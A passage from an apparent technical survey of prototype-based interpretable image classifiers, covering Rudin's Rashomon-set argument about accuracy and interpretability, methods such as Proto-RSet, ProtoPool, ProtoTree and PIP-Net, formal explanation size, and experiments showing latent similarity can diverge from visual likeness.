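With scarce data, the interpretability constraint lowers the error by two percentage points, even though the best possible interpretable classifier is two points worse than the best classifier overall. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can occur. They add that the constraint helps less when the full set of classifiers contains a nearly perfect one, because estimation error can then shrink faster as data grow. Oxford Flowers looks like such a case, since a strong black box reaches 99.7% on it.

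The inequality also has little bearing on the usual comparison with a matched baseline. A linear head on averaged patch vectors can't generally reproduce ProtoPNet's maxima and logarithms. Neither set of models contains the other, so either could be more accurate, even with unlimited data.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her argument is compatible with the inequality. She disputes that the gap is usually large enough to matter, and she has two premises:

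1. Many different models fit a typical dataset about equally well.
2. A large and varied set of accurate models probably contains an interpretable one.

If both are true, a person can choose the interpretable model and lose little or no accuracy. The set of accurate models is called the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crime in different ways. Formally, it contains every model f with

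L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

where L is the error on the training data and θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) uses the same idea to say when a trade-off exists: it arises when no interpretable model is in the set of accurate ones.

The first premise has good support for tables of data, in which each column means something on its own, such as age or income. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of model on a loan-default dataset with 23 features. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2% accuracy, boosted decision trees 72.3% and an interpretable model that adds up partial risk scores 73.8%. Accuracy varied by about two points between test sets. The models also relied on different features. The boosted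 trees depended most on an external risk rating, and the interpretable model on the number of recent credit inquiries.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute such results to noise in the labels. Whether a person repays a loan, for example, depends partly on later events, such as losing a job, that are not in the data. A complex model trained on noisy labels tends to fit the noise, and an analyst who notices this on held-out data switches to a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class then perform nearly as well as the best one.

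*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) begins its argument for the second premise with a calculation. If 1% of 100,000 models are accurate, a random sample of 526 has about a 99.5% chance of including at least one accurate model. If only 0.1% are accurate, the sample needs 5,156 models for the same chance. Semenova, Rudin and Parr concede that this is artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random.

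The 2024 paper by Rudin and colleagues also gives a better version of the argument, which treats models as points in a space where similar models lie close together. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. If four balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, each contains a simple model, so at least four simple models are also accurate. A larger Rashomon set has room for more balls. The assumption that a simple model is always nearby is reasonable for decision trees, because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones. Applying it to prototype models would require separate evidence that every accurate image network has a prototype model close to it.

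### Finding a model that exists

Neither premise implies that training will find the interpretable model, and Rudin admits that it may be hard to find. Finding the best model of a readable form can be infeasible even when that model makes no errors. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D) or (E and F)". If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no fast algorithm can reliably learn rules in this form. A fast algorithm can learn the same function if it is allowed to express it as a long chain of small "or" clauses joined by "and". But even ten yes-or-no features give 8,000 possible clauses, and a person would struggle to read the result. In this example, requiring a readable rule doesn't lower the best achievable accuracy, but it makes learning infeasible.

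Rudin replies that such results describe the worst case, and that better algorithms often solve the cases people care about. For example, an algorithm called CORELS took less than a minute to find the best short list of rules for predicting whether people in a Florida county would be arrested again. The list has three rules about age, sex and earlier offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors.

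Unlike CORELS, which can prove that its rule list is optimal, gradient descent does not guarantee that a ProtoPNet's backbone and prototypes are optimal. A weak result from a prototype model may therefore be due to poor optimization. The large gains from tuning in the ProtoPNeXt study suggest that poor optimization explained part of the accuracy gap in early comparisons.

### From tables to images

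The evidence for Rudin's premises comes largely from tabular data. Semenova, Rudin and Parr examined 52 public datasets using decision trees and polynomial regression. But clear, correctly labelled photographs of birds have little of the noise that makes Rashomon sets large, because a bird's species hardly depends on chance. The 2024 paper by Rudin and colleagues limits its main claims to noisy tabular data and gives an example where a complicated function produces the labels without noise and the Rashomon set is extremely small. Identifying species from photographs may be close to that example.

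A Rashomon set can also be large for reasons other than noise. Almost any method does well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the classes are far apart. The same paper cites experiments on medical images, among other tasks, in which changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training) could greatly change how the final model behaved. So there seem to be many different image networks of similar accuracy. This supports the first premise for images but not the second, since all of these networks may be black boxes.

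Rudin also replies more directly, without relying on Rashomon sets. Her 2018 paper presents ProtoPNet as an interpretable network that is about as accurate as the black box it came from. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues extend the claim to "even the most challenging of benchmark datasets", citing ProtoPNet, Concept Whitening and concept bottleneck models. The measured accuracies support only a weaker claim, because whether a model loses accuracy depends on the baseline. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) still calls matching black boxes with truly interpretable models an "unresolved" challenge, and Elhadri and colleagues include better predictive performance among their five recommended directions for research on part prototypes.

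Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Benchmarks hold the data fixed, but Rudin argues that in practice people use a model to find faults in their data, correct them and train again. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger improvements. This is a good reason to expect interpretability to raise accuracy in some projects, although we can't tell from one project how often it does.

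### The backbone stays opaque

Another objection is that prototype models can match the accuracy of black boxes but are only partly interpretable. A person can follow the last steps of a ProtoPNet but not its backbone. If the interpretability constraint affects so little of the model, its small effect on accuracy isn't surprising.

*Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) splits the classification head of a trained black box into part prototypes that together reproduce the head exactly, so accuracy is guaranteed to stay the same and the network needs no retraining. If explaining the last step in terms of prototypes is enough to make a model interpretable, then interpretability does not have to reduce accuracy. But the explanation still depends on which inputs the opaque backbone maps to similar latent vectors, and *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) argues that two inputs can have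 similar vectors without sharing any features that a person would recognise.

Interpretability comes in degrees. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can understand, from partially interpretable ones. They generally prefer fully interpretable models for tabular data, but for images they recommend networks that show some of their intermediate steps. Partial interpretability can still expose faults, such as a prototype that shows text on a scan.

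This reply narrows the conclusion, though. A short list of rules for predicting arrests is interpretable from input to output, so its accuracy is evidence that full interpretability need not reduce accuracy, whereas ProtoPNet's accuracy is evidence only about a much weaker constraint. By the subset argument, a weaker constraint excludes fewer models, so it can't lower the best achievable accuracy by more than a stronger one does. Nobody has shown that an image classifier could be interpretable all the way from the pixels with the same accuracy.

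### Proto-RSet: many last layers over one latent space

In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) brought Rashomon sets to image classification so that people could correct a ProtoPNet. A person can easily spot a prototype that shows background, but removing it properly usually requires retraining, which can take days over several rounds of corrections. Their method, Proto-RSet, computes a large set of alternative models in advance, then picks one that satisfies the person's request.

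The Rashomon set of all possible ProtoPNets is far too complicated to compute. Proto-RSet therefore trains one reference model, freezes its backbone and prototypes, and varies only the last layer's weights. Each prototype has a weight only for its own class, so 2,000 prototypes need 2,000 weights instead of 400,000.

With everything else frozen, the training loss is a convex function of these weights, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point w*. Near that point, the loss is approximately

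loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where the matrix H records how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. The weights that keep the loss below a chosen limit form an ellipsoid around w*. Donnelly and colleagues usually set the limit 10% above the lowest loss. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the weights can change a lot with little effect, and short where the model is sensitive.

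To remove a prototype, the program sets its weight to zero and looks for the part of the ellipsoid where this is true. For example, suppose two prototypes respond to nearly the same marks and both have a weight of 1 at the lowest point. Let x and y be the changes in their weights, and let the loss rise by

(x + y)² + 0.01 (x − y)²

If the lowest loss is 0.5, a 10% limit allows a rise of 0.05. Deleting the first prototype means x = −1. If the second weight stays the same, the loss rises by 1.01, far above the limit. But if the second weight increases from 1 to 1.98, the loss rises by only 0.04, so the model without the first prototype is in the set. If the prototypes were less alike and the factor were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the smallest possible rise would be 0.08, and the program would report that this prototype can't be removed.

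Similarly, when Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype of the least auklet from a model trained on birds, the weight of another rose from 5.0 to 9.0. A user can also require a prototype to have a minimum weight. If no model meets all the requests, the program can add randomly chosen patches from the training images as new prototypes and recompute the set of models.

### How well the corrections worked

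Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on images of birds, cars and dogs, using six backbones for each. Computing the set took less than 20 minutes in all 18 tests. They then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes, one at a time. Accuracy held steady, and no removal took more than a few seconds. Deleting the prototypes and refitting all the other weights in the last layer also preserved accuracy, so Proto-RSet's advantage over that simple method is speed.

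For a user study, the researchers added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet on the photographs. Of its 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly showed only a square. Volunteers recruited online had to find and remove such prototypes. Of the 51 who finished, the researchers excluded 20 who had found two or fewer of the 27 or had removed more than two prototypes that came from photographs without squares. The other 31 removed an average of 80.8 prototypes in 33.6 minutes. The table compares four ways of carrying out the volunteers' removal requests. ProtoPDebug is an earlier method that retrains the network.

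| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Set weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Set weights to zero, retrain last layer | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug and much more predictable. It was only four times as fast as retraining the last layer, which lowered accuracy by about as much but can leave some weight on prototypes the user wanted to remove. Two fifths of the volunteers failed a fairly lenient test and were excluded, which makes the tool look easier to use than it was. Accuracy also didn't improve, although the validation photographs had no squares, so the removed prototypes should have been useless on them. The backbone had learned from the photographs marked with squares, and Proto-RSet cannot change the backbone.

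The other case study used HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images in seven categories. The reference model had 21 prototypes, and the researchers judged that ten of them either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of the ten raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet flagged the tenth as necessary, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They then added 25 random patches as prototypes, nine of which showed mainly background. After that, they could remove all ten prototypes they had originally rejected, along with the nine background patches, and accuracy was again 70.4%.

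This is Rudin's argument on a small scale. With the original prototypes, no accurate model satisfied the person's request, so meeting it lowered accuracy by about 12 points. A larger set of candidates contained a model that satisfied the request without that loss. But the new model had 27 prototypes, up from 12 after the first round of removals, so the person had more to check.

The experiments support the first premise for the last layer of an image classifier, where many combinations of weights do about equally well. They don't test the most important form of the second premise, which is whether an interpretable model can match the accurate black boxes for a task, because every model in the set is already a ProtoPNet. Donnelly and colleagues point out that Proto-RSet is not the entire Rashomon set of ProtoPNets. Proto-RSet's guarantee covers only the loss on the training data, so the evidence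 for steady accuracy on new pictures comes from experiments.

All the models in the set also share one latent space, so they can differ in how much weight they give a match with a wing prototype, but not in which patches match it. If the backbone places a patch of sky close to the wing prototype, every model in the set gives that patch the same high similarity score. A user can remove the prototype or lower its weight, but correcting the match would require a different backbone.

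## How many vectors an explanation needs

A ProtoPNet for 200 bird species computes 2,000 prototype scores for every photograph, but a user typically sees about ten of them. Those ten can be accurate without determining the prediction, because the other 1,990 scores also count towards some species' logit. An explanation that lists only the best matches is short, but it is complete only if the facts it lists are enough to determine the prediction.

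*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an invented classifier for two species of penguin. The table gives the weights in the classifier's head and the scores for two pictures.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, picture 1 | Score, picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
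| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For picture 1, the logits are 47 for emperor penguin and 115 for royal penguin, so the classifier predicts royal. For picture 2, they are 137 and 115, so it predicts emperor. The best match in both pictures is the royal beak, with a score of 8, so the explanation "because it has a royal penguin's beak" fits both pictures equally well.

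Adding one more score makes the explanation of picture 1 complete. Suppose a person knows that the royal beak scores 8, that the emperor neck patch scores 3, and that no other prototype scores higher than 3. In the worst case for royal, the emperor beak and the back and belly each score 3, and the royal crest scores 0. Royal still wins, by 95 to 81. The added score is evidence for emperor, but it is necessary for the proof because it limits how much evidence for emperor there can be.

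### Merging and sharing prototypes

A model with fewer prototypes leaves less to check. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, start from a trained ProtoPNet and merge prototypes of different classes. They can't simply merge the nearest ones, because ProtoPNet's training pushes the prototypes of different classes apart, even when two of them show the same kind of wing. They therefore compare the scores that two prototypes p and q produce on every training picture x:

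similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σₓ (s_p(x) − s_q(x))²

The similarity of two prototypes is 1 divided by the sum of the squared differences between their scores on the same pictures. If prototype p scores 4, 1 and 3 on three pictures and prototype q scores 3.5, 1 and 3, their similarity is 1/0.25 = 4. A prototype that scores 1, 4 and 1 has a similarity to p of 1/22, or about 0.05. The program deletes one prototype of each very similar pair, and the class that loses its prototype uses the other one instead. It does this in rounds and briefly retrains the head after each. In one case, it merged 18 prototypes from 17 classes into one prototype for a belly brighter than the wings.

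With a ResNet-34 backbone, merging 2,000 bird prototypes down to 400 gave 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a ProtoPNet trained with 400 from the start. So it helps to begin with many prototypes, even if most are later merged. Rymarczyk and colleagues also prove that, as in the projection theorem, merging can't change a prediction if the gap between the top two logits is large enough. However, their proof assumes that merged prototypes are close together in latent space, while the method is meant to merge pairs that may not be close.

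ProtoPool learns which shared prototypes each class uses. Each class has ten slots, and each slot holds a probability for every prototype in a common pool of 202 prototypes for birds or 195 for cars. Training adds random noise to the values that a softmax turns into these probabilities, and gradually sharpens the softmax until one prototype has nearly all the probability in each slot. A penalty discourages assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same class. According to *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, accuracy on cars falls from 88.9% to 64.5% with an ordinary softmax, and to 30.8% if the penalty is also removed.

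ProtoPool also scores a prototype by its highest similarity in the picture minus its average similarity over all positions, rather than by the highest similarity alone. A wing prototype with a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52 scores 5.58, while a sky prototype that matches nearly everywhere scores close to zero. The subtraction barely affected accuracy on birds (85.5% with it, 85.3% without). However, 40 online workers rated the highlighted features as more salient with it, giving an average of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.85 without it. Accuracy stopped rising at about 200 prototypes in the pool and ten slots per class.

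### Following one path through a tree

ProtoTree (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020, *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*) arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, with one at each branching point. A picture goes right if the prototype is present and left if it is absent. During training, presence is a matter of degree, and the paper gives the probability of going right as e^(−d), where d is the distance from the prototype to the nearest patch vector. A later study of the model squares the distance. If the probabilities of going right at two successive prototypes are 0.9 and 0.2, the path "right, then left" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Each path ends in a leaf with its own class probabilities, and the prediction is the average over all leaves, weighted by path probability.

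A nine-level tree for classifying bird species starts with 511 prototypes. Most of its leaves either strongly favour one species or favour none. Removing the leaves that favour none, and the branches that lead only to them, reduces the tree to about 202 prototypes, while accuracy stays at 82.2%.

After training, a person can replace the probabilities with yes-or-no answers by taking the right branch whenever the probability exceeds 0.5. This gives the same prediction as the full calculation for 98.7% of test pictures and lowers accuracy only to 82.1%. The average path then has 8.3 prototypes, and the longest has nine. The average can't be much shorter, since telling apart 200 equally common classes takes at least 7.6 yes-or-no answers on average.

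This explanation is short and complete, because any picture with the same answers reaches the same leaf. But some of the answers are that a feature is missing. One of Nauta and colleagues' examples identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* objects that, in the worst case, a path could lead to "sparrow" entirely through missing features. Nauta and colleagues also found that prototypes near the root sometimes made less sense to a person, probably because one patch there has to divide many species into two groups.

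### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

*PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, keeps the weighted sum but makes most of the weights zero. Each entry of a patch vector stands for one prototype. As in OPAL, a softmax is applied across the entries at each position, so raising one lowers the others. A prototype's presence score is the highest value of its entry anywhere in the picture, and lies between 0 and 1. A class score is the sum of the presence scores multiplied by the class's nonnegative weights.

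Ordinary training does little to remove unnecessary weights. If three classes have scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, the softmax already gives the second class a probability of 98.3%, so lowering the other two scores would raise it by almost nothing. PIP-Net therefore replaces each score s with log(s² + 1) before the softmax during training. The probabilities are then proportional to s² + 1, which is 2.44, 43.25 and 5.41 here, and the second class gets only 85%. Cutting the weights behind the other two scores can still raise that probability. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone on birds, 99.3% of the weights were zero after training. A typical prediction involves about ten prototypes that are visibly present and have some weight, four of them for the predicted species.

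The trained model classifies a new picture using the plain scores, without a softmax. If no relevant prototype is present, every class score is close to zero, and the model can abstain. To test this, Nauta and colleagues set a threshold for each class so that the model accepted 95% of pictures of the kind it was trained on, then measured how many pictures of other kinds it accepted.

| Trained on | Accepted pets | Accepted birds | Accepted cars |
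|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| CUB-200-2011 | 8.1% | | 1.1% |
| Stanford Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | |

A model that detects fur and ears can easily reject a car. A bird species missing from the training data would be a harder test, since its wings and beak might resemble those of known species.

PIP-Net's scoring records whether a part is present but not how often, so it can't separate classes that differ only in the number of identical parts. On PartImageNet, a set of 158 more varied classes, PIP-Net reached 85% accuracy with 262 prototypes, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

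### Counts and accuracy

The next table gives each model's total number of prototypes and its accuracy. The ResNet-50 backbones of ProtoPool and ProtoTree had an advantage on birds because they were pretrained on photographs of living species.

| Model | Backbone | Bird prototypes | Bird accuracy | Car prototypes | Car accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 1,655 | 79.5% | 1,960 | 86.1% |
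| TesNet | ResNet-34 | 2,000 | 82.7% | 1,960 | 92.6% |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet-34 | 400 | 74.7% | 480 | 86.4% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-34 | 202 | 80.3% | 195 | 89.3% |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-50 | 202 | 85.5% | 195 | 88.9% |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | 202 | 82.2% | 195 | 86.6% |
| PIP-Net | ResNet-50 | 731 | 82.0% | 669 | 86.5% |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 495 | 84.3% | 515 | 88.2% |

With ResNet-34, ProtoPool is more accurate than ProtoPNet on both datasets, using about an eighth as many prototypes for birds and a tenth as many for cars. This isn't too surprising, because many of ProtoPNet's prototypes were redundant. TesNet, which keeps the full number but makes the prototypes within each class differ from one another, is still the most accurate of the ResNet-34 models.

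A low count can also be misleading. Nauta and colleagues describe a toy task in which the children in a drawing are happy if the drawing includes a sun or a dog. A model trained to use few prototypes could learn a single one that responds to both. Its explanations would be shorter than those of a model with separate prototypes for sun and dog, but harder to understand.

### ProtoQuant's pruning test

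Janusz and colleagues tested more directly what is lost when explanations are short. They used ProtoQuant, which learns a codebook of concept vectors for a frozen backbone, in this case ConvNeXt-Tiny. In a model trained to classify bird species, they kept only the largest weights for each species and set the rest to zero. They then trained some of the pruned models further, which apparently let the codebook vectors change.

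| Vectors allowed per species | Accuracy after pruning | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 87.76% | |
| 50 | 85.12% | |
| 30 | 82.78% | |
| 20 | 77.48% | |
| 10 | 67.21% | 86.07% |
| 8 | 62.72% | 84.78% |
| 5 | 56.14% | 78.24% |
| 1 | 31.26% | 42.03% |

Pruning to ten vectors per species lowers accuracy by 20.6 percentage points, but further training recovers 18.9 of them. Most of the initial loss therefore came from removing weights that the model had learned to use together, and the limit of ten itself accounts for only 1.7 points.

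Accuracy starts to fall noticeably with fewer than ten vectors per species. Even after further training, it is 3.0 points lower than the full model's with eight vectors, 9.5 points lower with five and 45.7 points lower with one. These numbers apply to one backbone and one dataset, and adapting the backbone as well might reduce the number of vectors needed.

The comparison also gives a reason to train a model specifically for ten-vector explanations. The ten largest terms of an unrestricted ProtoQuant would make a list of the same length, but the pruned model's 67.21% accuracy suggests that those terms alone often give the wrong answer. The codebook vectors originally settled in the middle of groups of patch vectors, but further training may move them away from the patches that illustrate them, and the accuracy figures don't show whether it does.

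With ten vectors per species, the retrained model still uses 1,498 in total, and a person who wants to know why an image wasn't classified as any other species may need many of them.

### Proving that no other class could win

Soria and colleagues count a set of reported similarities as an explanation only if every possible set of latent vectors that agrees with those similarities leads to the same class. They call this kind of explanation an abductive latent explanation.

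The simplest way to build an explanation is to list prototypes from the highest score down, as in the penguin example. Every unlisted prototype must then score between zero and the last listed score. After each addition, the program compares the predicted class with each rival, giving the unlisted prototypes the scores that most favor the rival. An unlisted prototype gets the last listed score if it carries more weight for the rival, and zero if it carries more weight for the predicted class. The list is complete once the predicted class wins every comparison.

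Another method uses the positions of the prototypes in latent space, which are known in advance. By the triangle inequality, the distance from a patch vector z to prototype p limits the distance from z to any other prototype q, just as it does with angles:

|d(p, q) − d(z, p)| ≤ d(z, q) ≤ d(z, p) + d(p, q)

The lower limit holds because d(p, q) is at most d(z, p) + d(z, q), and d(z, p) is at most d(z, q) + d(p, q).

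For example, suppose a picture has a single patch vector z. Class A has one prototype, p, and class B has two, q and r. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. The distance from p is 1.5 to q and 0.3 to r. The program first reports that z is 0.2 from p, which gives A a logit of 3.26 by ProtoPNet's formula with ε = 0.0001.

The distance from z to q must then be between 1.3 and 1.7, so q's score is at most 0.47. The distance from z to r must be between 0.1 and 0.5, so r's score could be as high as 4.61. Class B could therefore score up to 5.07, more than A's 3.26, so the prediction isn't yet certain. The program next reports the distance from z to r, which is 0.45 and gives r a score of 1.78. Class B can now score at most 2.25, so the program can predict A after reporting two distances, without reporting the distance to q.

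A photograph with a 7 by 7 grid needs a larger explanation, because a prototype's score is its highest at any of the 49 positions, and knowing where one patch vector lies doesn't limit where the other 48 can be. The program adds pairs of a patch and a prototype, nearest pairs first, until the proof succeeds. It then tries removing each pair in turn and keeps only those the proof needs, although a different set of pairs might be smaller. With 2,000 prototypes, the largest possible explanation contains all 98,000 pairs.

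### Correct and incorrect predictions

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet per dataset and measured the average size of its explanations. The "listed" columns count prototypes in order of score, and the "pairs" columns count the distances needed with the triangle inequality.

| Dataset | Listed, correct | Listed, incorrect | Pairs, correct | Pairs, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
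| CIFAR-100 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
| Oxford Flowers | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 | 973.5 |
| Oxford Pets | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
| Stanford Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

A correct bird prediction needs 217 listed prototypes on average, but explanations usually list only ten. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations for their models are misleading. The averages don't quite establish that for cars, because correct car predictions need only 12.3 prototypes on average and many of them may need ten or fewer.

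Listing a prototype's score implies a limit at each of 49 positions, so Soria and colleagues multiply the list's length by 49 before comparing it with the number of pairs. By that measure, the pairs are far more compact for correct bird predictions (671 against 10,632). But the list is still shorter for a person to read, with 217 prototypes compared with 671 distances for the pairs.

Incorrect predictions needed larger explanations than correct ones on every dataset where the researchers sampled incorrect predictions. For birds and pets, the distance method had to include every pair. Soria and colleagues suggest using the size of an explanation as a sign of uncertainty. This makes sense, because when the top class leads by only a little, there are many ways another class could overtake it, and the program has to rule them all out. For the same reason, explanation size may add little information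 beyond the gap between the top two logits, which is much easier to compute.

The definition is also strict because the program must rule out every combination of scores within its limits, including those no photograph could produce. A smaller set of facts might be enough for all real bird photographs, but proving that would require knowing which latent vectors the backbone can produce. The large numbers are therefore what this method needs for a guarantee, and they may overstate what a person needs in practice.

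### Explanation size by architecture

Soria and colleagues later extended the method to models that measure closeness in other ways. The table gives the average number of listed prototypes across correct and incorrect predictions. The researchers did not manage to train ProtoPool on flowers or pets.

| Model | Flowers | Pets | Birds | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 | 83.9% |
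| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 257 | 63 | 95 | 81.4% |
| ProtoPool | | | 67 | 82.5% |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 | 86.8% |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 | 82.7% |

On birds, PIP-Net needs an average of 18 prototypes to explain a prediction and ProtoPNet needs 314, while their accuracy differs by 1.2 points. TesNet is the most accurate of the five models and has the second-shortest explanations, so longer explanations don't go with higher accuracy here. The number of prototypes also varies widely between pictures. PIP-Net's standard deviation on birds is 38, about twice its average, so some predictions need far more than 18.

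PIP-Net's design allows two other kinds of proof. The first relies on the presence values at each position adding up to 1, so if one prototype has a value of 0.9 there, no other can have more than 0.1. The second relies on PIP-Net's many zero weights. The program can start with the few prototypes that have any weight for the predicted class, which gives that class's exact score, and then add only those needed to limit the rival classes' scores. This second approach reduces the explanations to 103 prototypes on flowers and 30 on pets. Soria and colleagues describe PIP-Net's explanations as the smallest on all three datasets, but TesNet's on pets appear to be smaller, at 4.4% of the prototypes, or about 16 if there are ten for each of the 37 breeds.

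For models based on Euclidean distance, a tighter geometric method can shorten proofs made of pairs. If a patch vector is 3 from one prototype and 4 from another, and the prototypes are 5 apart, the patch must lie within 2.4 of a known point on the line between them. Each further distance either shrinks this region or leaves it unchanged. For ProtoPNet on flowers, the method reduced the average explanation from 5,273 pairs to 675. On birds it needed 1,349 pairs and took about 41 minutes per picture, while listing prototypes took one second. With TesNet and the Gaussian model, both geometric methods ran out of time on birds.

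Soria and colleagues prefer to compare architectures by relative size, which is the size of an explanation divided by the largest size possible. This can reverse the ranking by absolute size. ProtoPool's 67 prototypes are 30.5% of its pool, while ProtoPNet's 314 are about 16% of 2,000, so ProtoPool looks worse although its list is less than a quarter as long. A model could also lower its relative size by adding prototypes that it never uses. The absolute number matters more to someone who has to read the explanation, and none of the five models matches ProtoTree's on birds, where at most nine yes-or-no answers determine the prediction. But a person can check a "no" only by looking over the whole picture, because each "no" is a claim about all 49 positions.

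## Whether closeness in latent space means looking alike

Each line of a prototype-based explanation pairs a patch of the new photograph with a patch of a training photograph and gives a similarity score. The score measures how close the two patches are in the backbone's latent space. Whether they also look alike to a person, and whether the likeness a person sees produced the score, depends on how the backbone arranges that space. A reader will probably assume both and conclude that the model chose the class because of this likeness.

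In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues turned this reasoning into a testable claim. They argue that ProtoPNet's explanations work only if patches that are close in latent space also look similar to a person, and vice versa. They found counterexamples in both directions.

### Invisible noise and JPEG compression

Their first experiment starts with a bird photograph that ProtoPNet classifies correctly and a prototype that matches it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. A program then changes the pixels in 40 small steps to lower the prototype's score there and raise it somewhere else. No colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a person can't see the difference. In one example, the head prototype ended up scoring higher on the bird's stomach than it originally had on the head, and the model still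 named the right species.

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated this with 200 photographs for each of two backbones and tested the five best-matching prototypes in each. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one of the five matched better in the new place. They also tried adversarial training, which adds similar noise to the training pictures so that the model learns to ignore it.

| Backbone | Success, ordinary training | Success, adversarial training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
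|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 34.0% | 75.8% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 93.0% | 27.0% | 79.6% | 58.8% |

One success in five is a lenient criterion, and such noise fools ordinary classifiers just as easily. The experiment shows that a prototype head doesn't protect against a known weakness of backbones, and that the known remedy lowers accuracy by about 20 points. In practice, though, hardly anyone will alter bird photographs this way.

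The other experiment is closer to everyday use. JPEG compression makes image files smaller but leaves marks that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed all the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species, chosen at random, as might happen if a dataset came from two sources. The three models they trained were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs with the same species compressed, but only 45% to 50% accurate when none of the test photographs were compressed. The two tests differ only in the photographs of those 100 species, about half of the total, so accuracy on that half must have fallen by 63 to 72 points.

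The scores of the best-matching prototypes also dropped sharply without the compression marks, although the patches looked the same to a person. This is more troubling than the head on the stomach because the explanation looks right. It pairs one bird's head with another's, and nothing in it shows that much of the score comes from compression marks.

Compressing a random half of the training pictures, regardless of species, largely solved this problem. The gap between the two tests shrank to less than two points, although some scores still changed. However, someone would have to suspect compression before trying this remedy, and nothing in the explanations suggests that compression is the cause.

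### What people make of the matches

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on 950 online workers, 50 in each of 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four different classes and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

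They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that produce heat maps, BagNet and GradCAM. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the picture, and GradCAM is a post-hoc method that highlights the regions behind an ordinary network's prediction. The last column covers only pictures the model classified correctly, and guessing would give 25%.

| Method | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Picked the right class of four |
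|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

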